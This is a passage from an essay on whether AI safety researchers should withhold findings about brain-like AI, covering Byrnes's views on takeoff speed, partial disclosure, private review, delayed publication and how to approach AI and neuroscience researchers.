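A similar exchange followed Byrnes's claim that brain-like AI could become superintelligent soon after it first does anything impressive. A commenter who had spent years in a laboratory that modelled the cortex expected such systems to work badly for some time first. He wanted to know why Byrnes disagreed, but said he would not ask because sharing the reasoning would be an information hazard. He asked Byrnes to think it over privately.

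Byrnes answered in general terms that people are already trying to make small versions of brain-like algorithms run efficiently, long before those versions do anything useful, so that work will be under way by the time one succeeds. The reply is reasonable, but it leaves out details of the cortex that might have convinced the commenter or shown him a mistake.

The disagreement over how fast brain-like AI would improve affects the case for secrecy. Withholding the algorithm would be more valuable if improvement were sudden, because developers would have little time to correct their mistakes, and openness would be less dangerous if it were slow. People who withhold their evidence about the speed of takeoff are therefore asking others to accept secrecy partly on trust.

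Outsiders should not treat a refusal to explain as evidence either way, since a researcher might refuse whether her argument is sound or flawed. They can ask her for predictions to check later. She can also publish a digital fingerprint of her document, a short code calculated from its text. If she later releases the document, others can recalculate the code to confirm that she has not changed the text. Like the dates on the wartime physics papers, the fingerprint protects her claim to the discovery, but nobody can correct her errors until she releases the document.

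### Choices between silence and full publication

A researcher can often share part of a finding. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished what a brain system computes from the procedure it uses and from the neurons that carry it out. For example, someone could report that a program alphabetizes names without describing how it sorts them. Byrnes has said that most of his series stays at the level of what the brain computes. He writes a lot about what the brain's learning signals measure and much less about how the brain uses them to learn.

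This kind of summary gives critics something to evaluate, but it is not always safe. If Marblestone is right that the brain's training signals are important, a description of what those signals measure could give engineers much of what they need. The researcher therefore has to know which part of her finding would be most valuable to them.

She can also ask a few people to review the finding in private. Conjecture calculates that if each reviewer has a 95% chance of keeping the secret, the chance that all of them keep it is 86% for three reviewers and 77% for five. Three or four readers might catch most of the serious mistakes. She should include someone who doubts that the finding is dangerous, because reviewers who share her worries are unlikely to tell her those worries are unfounded. A specialist could also check whether somebody has already published it.

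Researchers can also delay publication. This works best when they set a condition for ending the delay, such as another laboratory announcing the same result or safety researchers finishing a particular piece of work. Without such a condition, the delay can last indefinitely because nobody has to reconsider it. Soares noted that waiting also leaves others less time to build on a result and makes it more likely that someone will waste effort rediscovering it.

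People can sometimes act on a warning before they know the details. On 2 December 2026, the US government said that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. The announcement came with an urgent call for stronger encryption (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AI Discoveries Prompt Urgent Call to Strengthen Encryption*). Computer users could begin switching to safer systems without knowing how the attacks worked. A similar warning about the cortex would be less useful because developers have no safer system to adopt. Flourish and its competitors would also learn from it that there was something to find.

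Finally, the researcher can choose a different question. She then has nothing to hide from colleagues, and no committee has to debate a paper after the experiment is done. But she will not learn whether the danger was real, and like MIRI's researchers before 2018, she may avoid more ideas than she needs to. She is less likely to do so if she has a well-defined alternative, such as Byrnes's programme on social drives.

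### Talking to people who build AI

A safety researcher who withholds her own findings may want others to do the same. Byrnes warns against accusing AI researchers of bringing about the apocalypse, because he thinks this makes them angry and less willing to listen next time, even to someone with a better argument. He also thinks a campaign to sabotage their work would attract the wrong kind of people to AI safety.

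If he could, he might make the leading AGI researchers stop until safety research had caught up. Since he can't, he recommends treating them as future allies. He writes introductions to the subject, answers objections politely when it comes up, and looks for more rigorous arguments that AGI is dangerous. He thinks people can be more direct with a researcher who already accepts the danger. He acknowledges that some reasonable people have considered all the arguments and still put the chance of catastrophe below 10%.

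This advice applies even more to neuroscientists, many of whom have never thought of their work as AI research. A scientist studying the cortex to treat epilepsy would probably resent hearing that she was endangering humanity. She might be more receptive to a conversation about which results an AI company could use, or to a grant for studying the hypothalamus. But she would also want to know why studying the cortex is so dangerous, and the most convincing answer might be the explanation that Byrnes does not want to publish.
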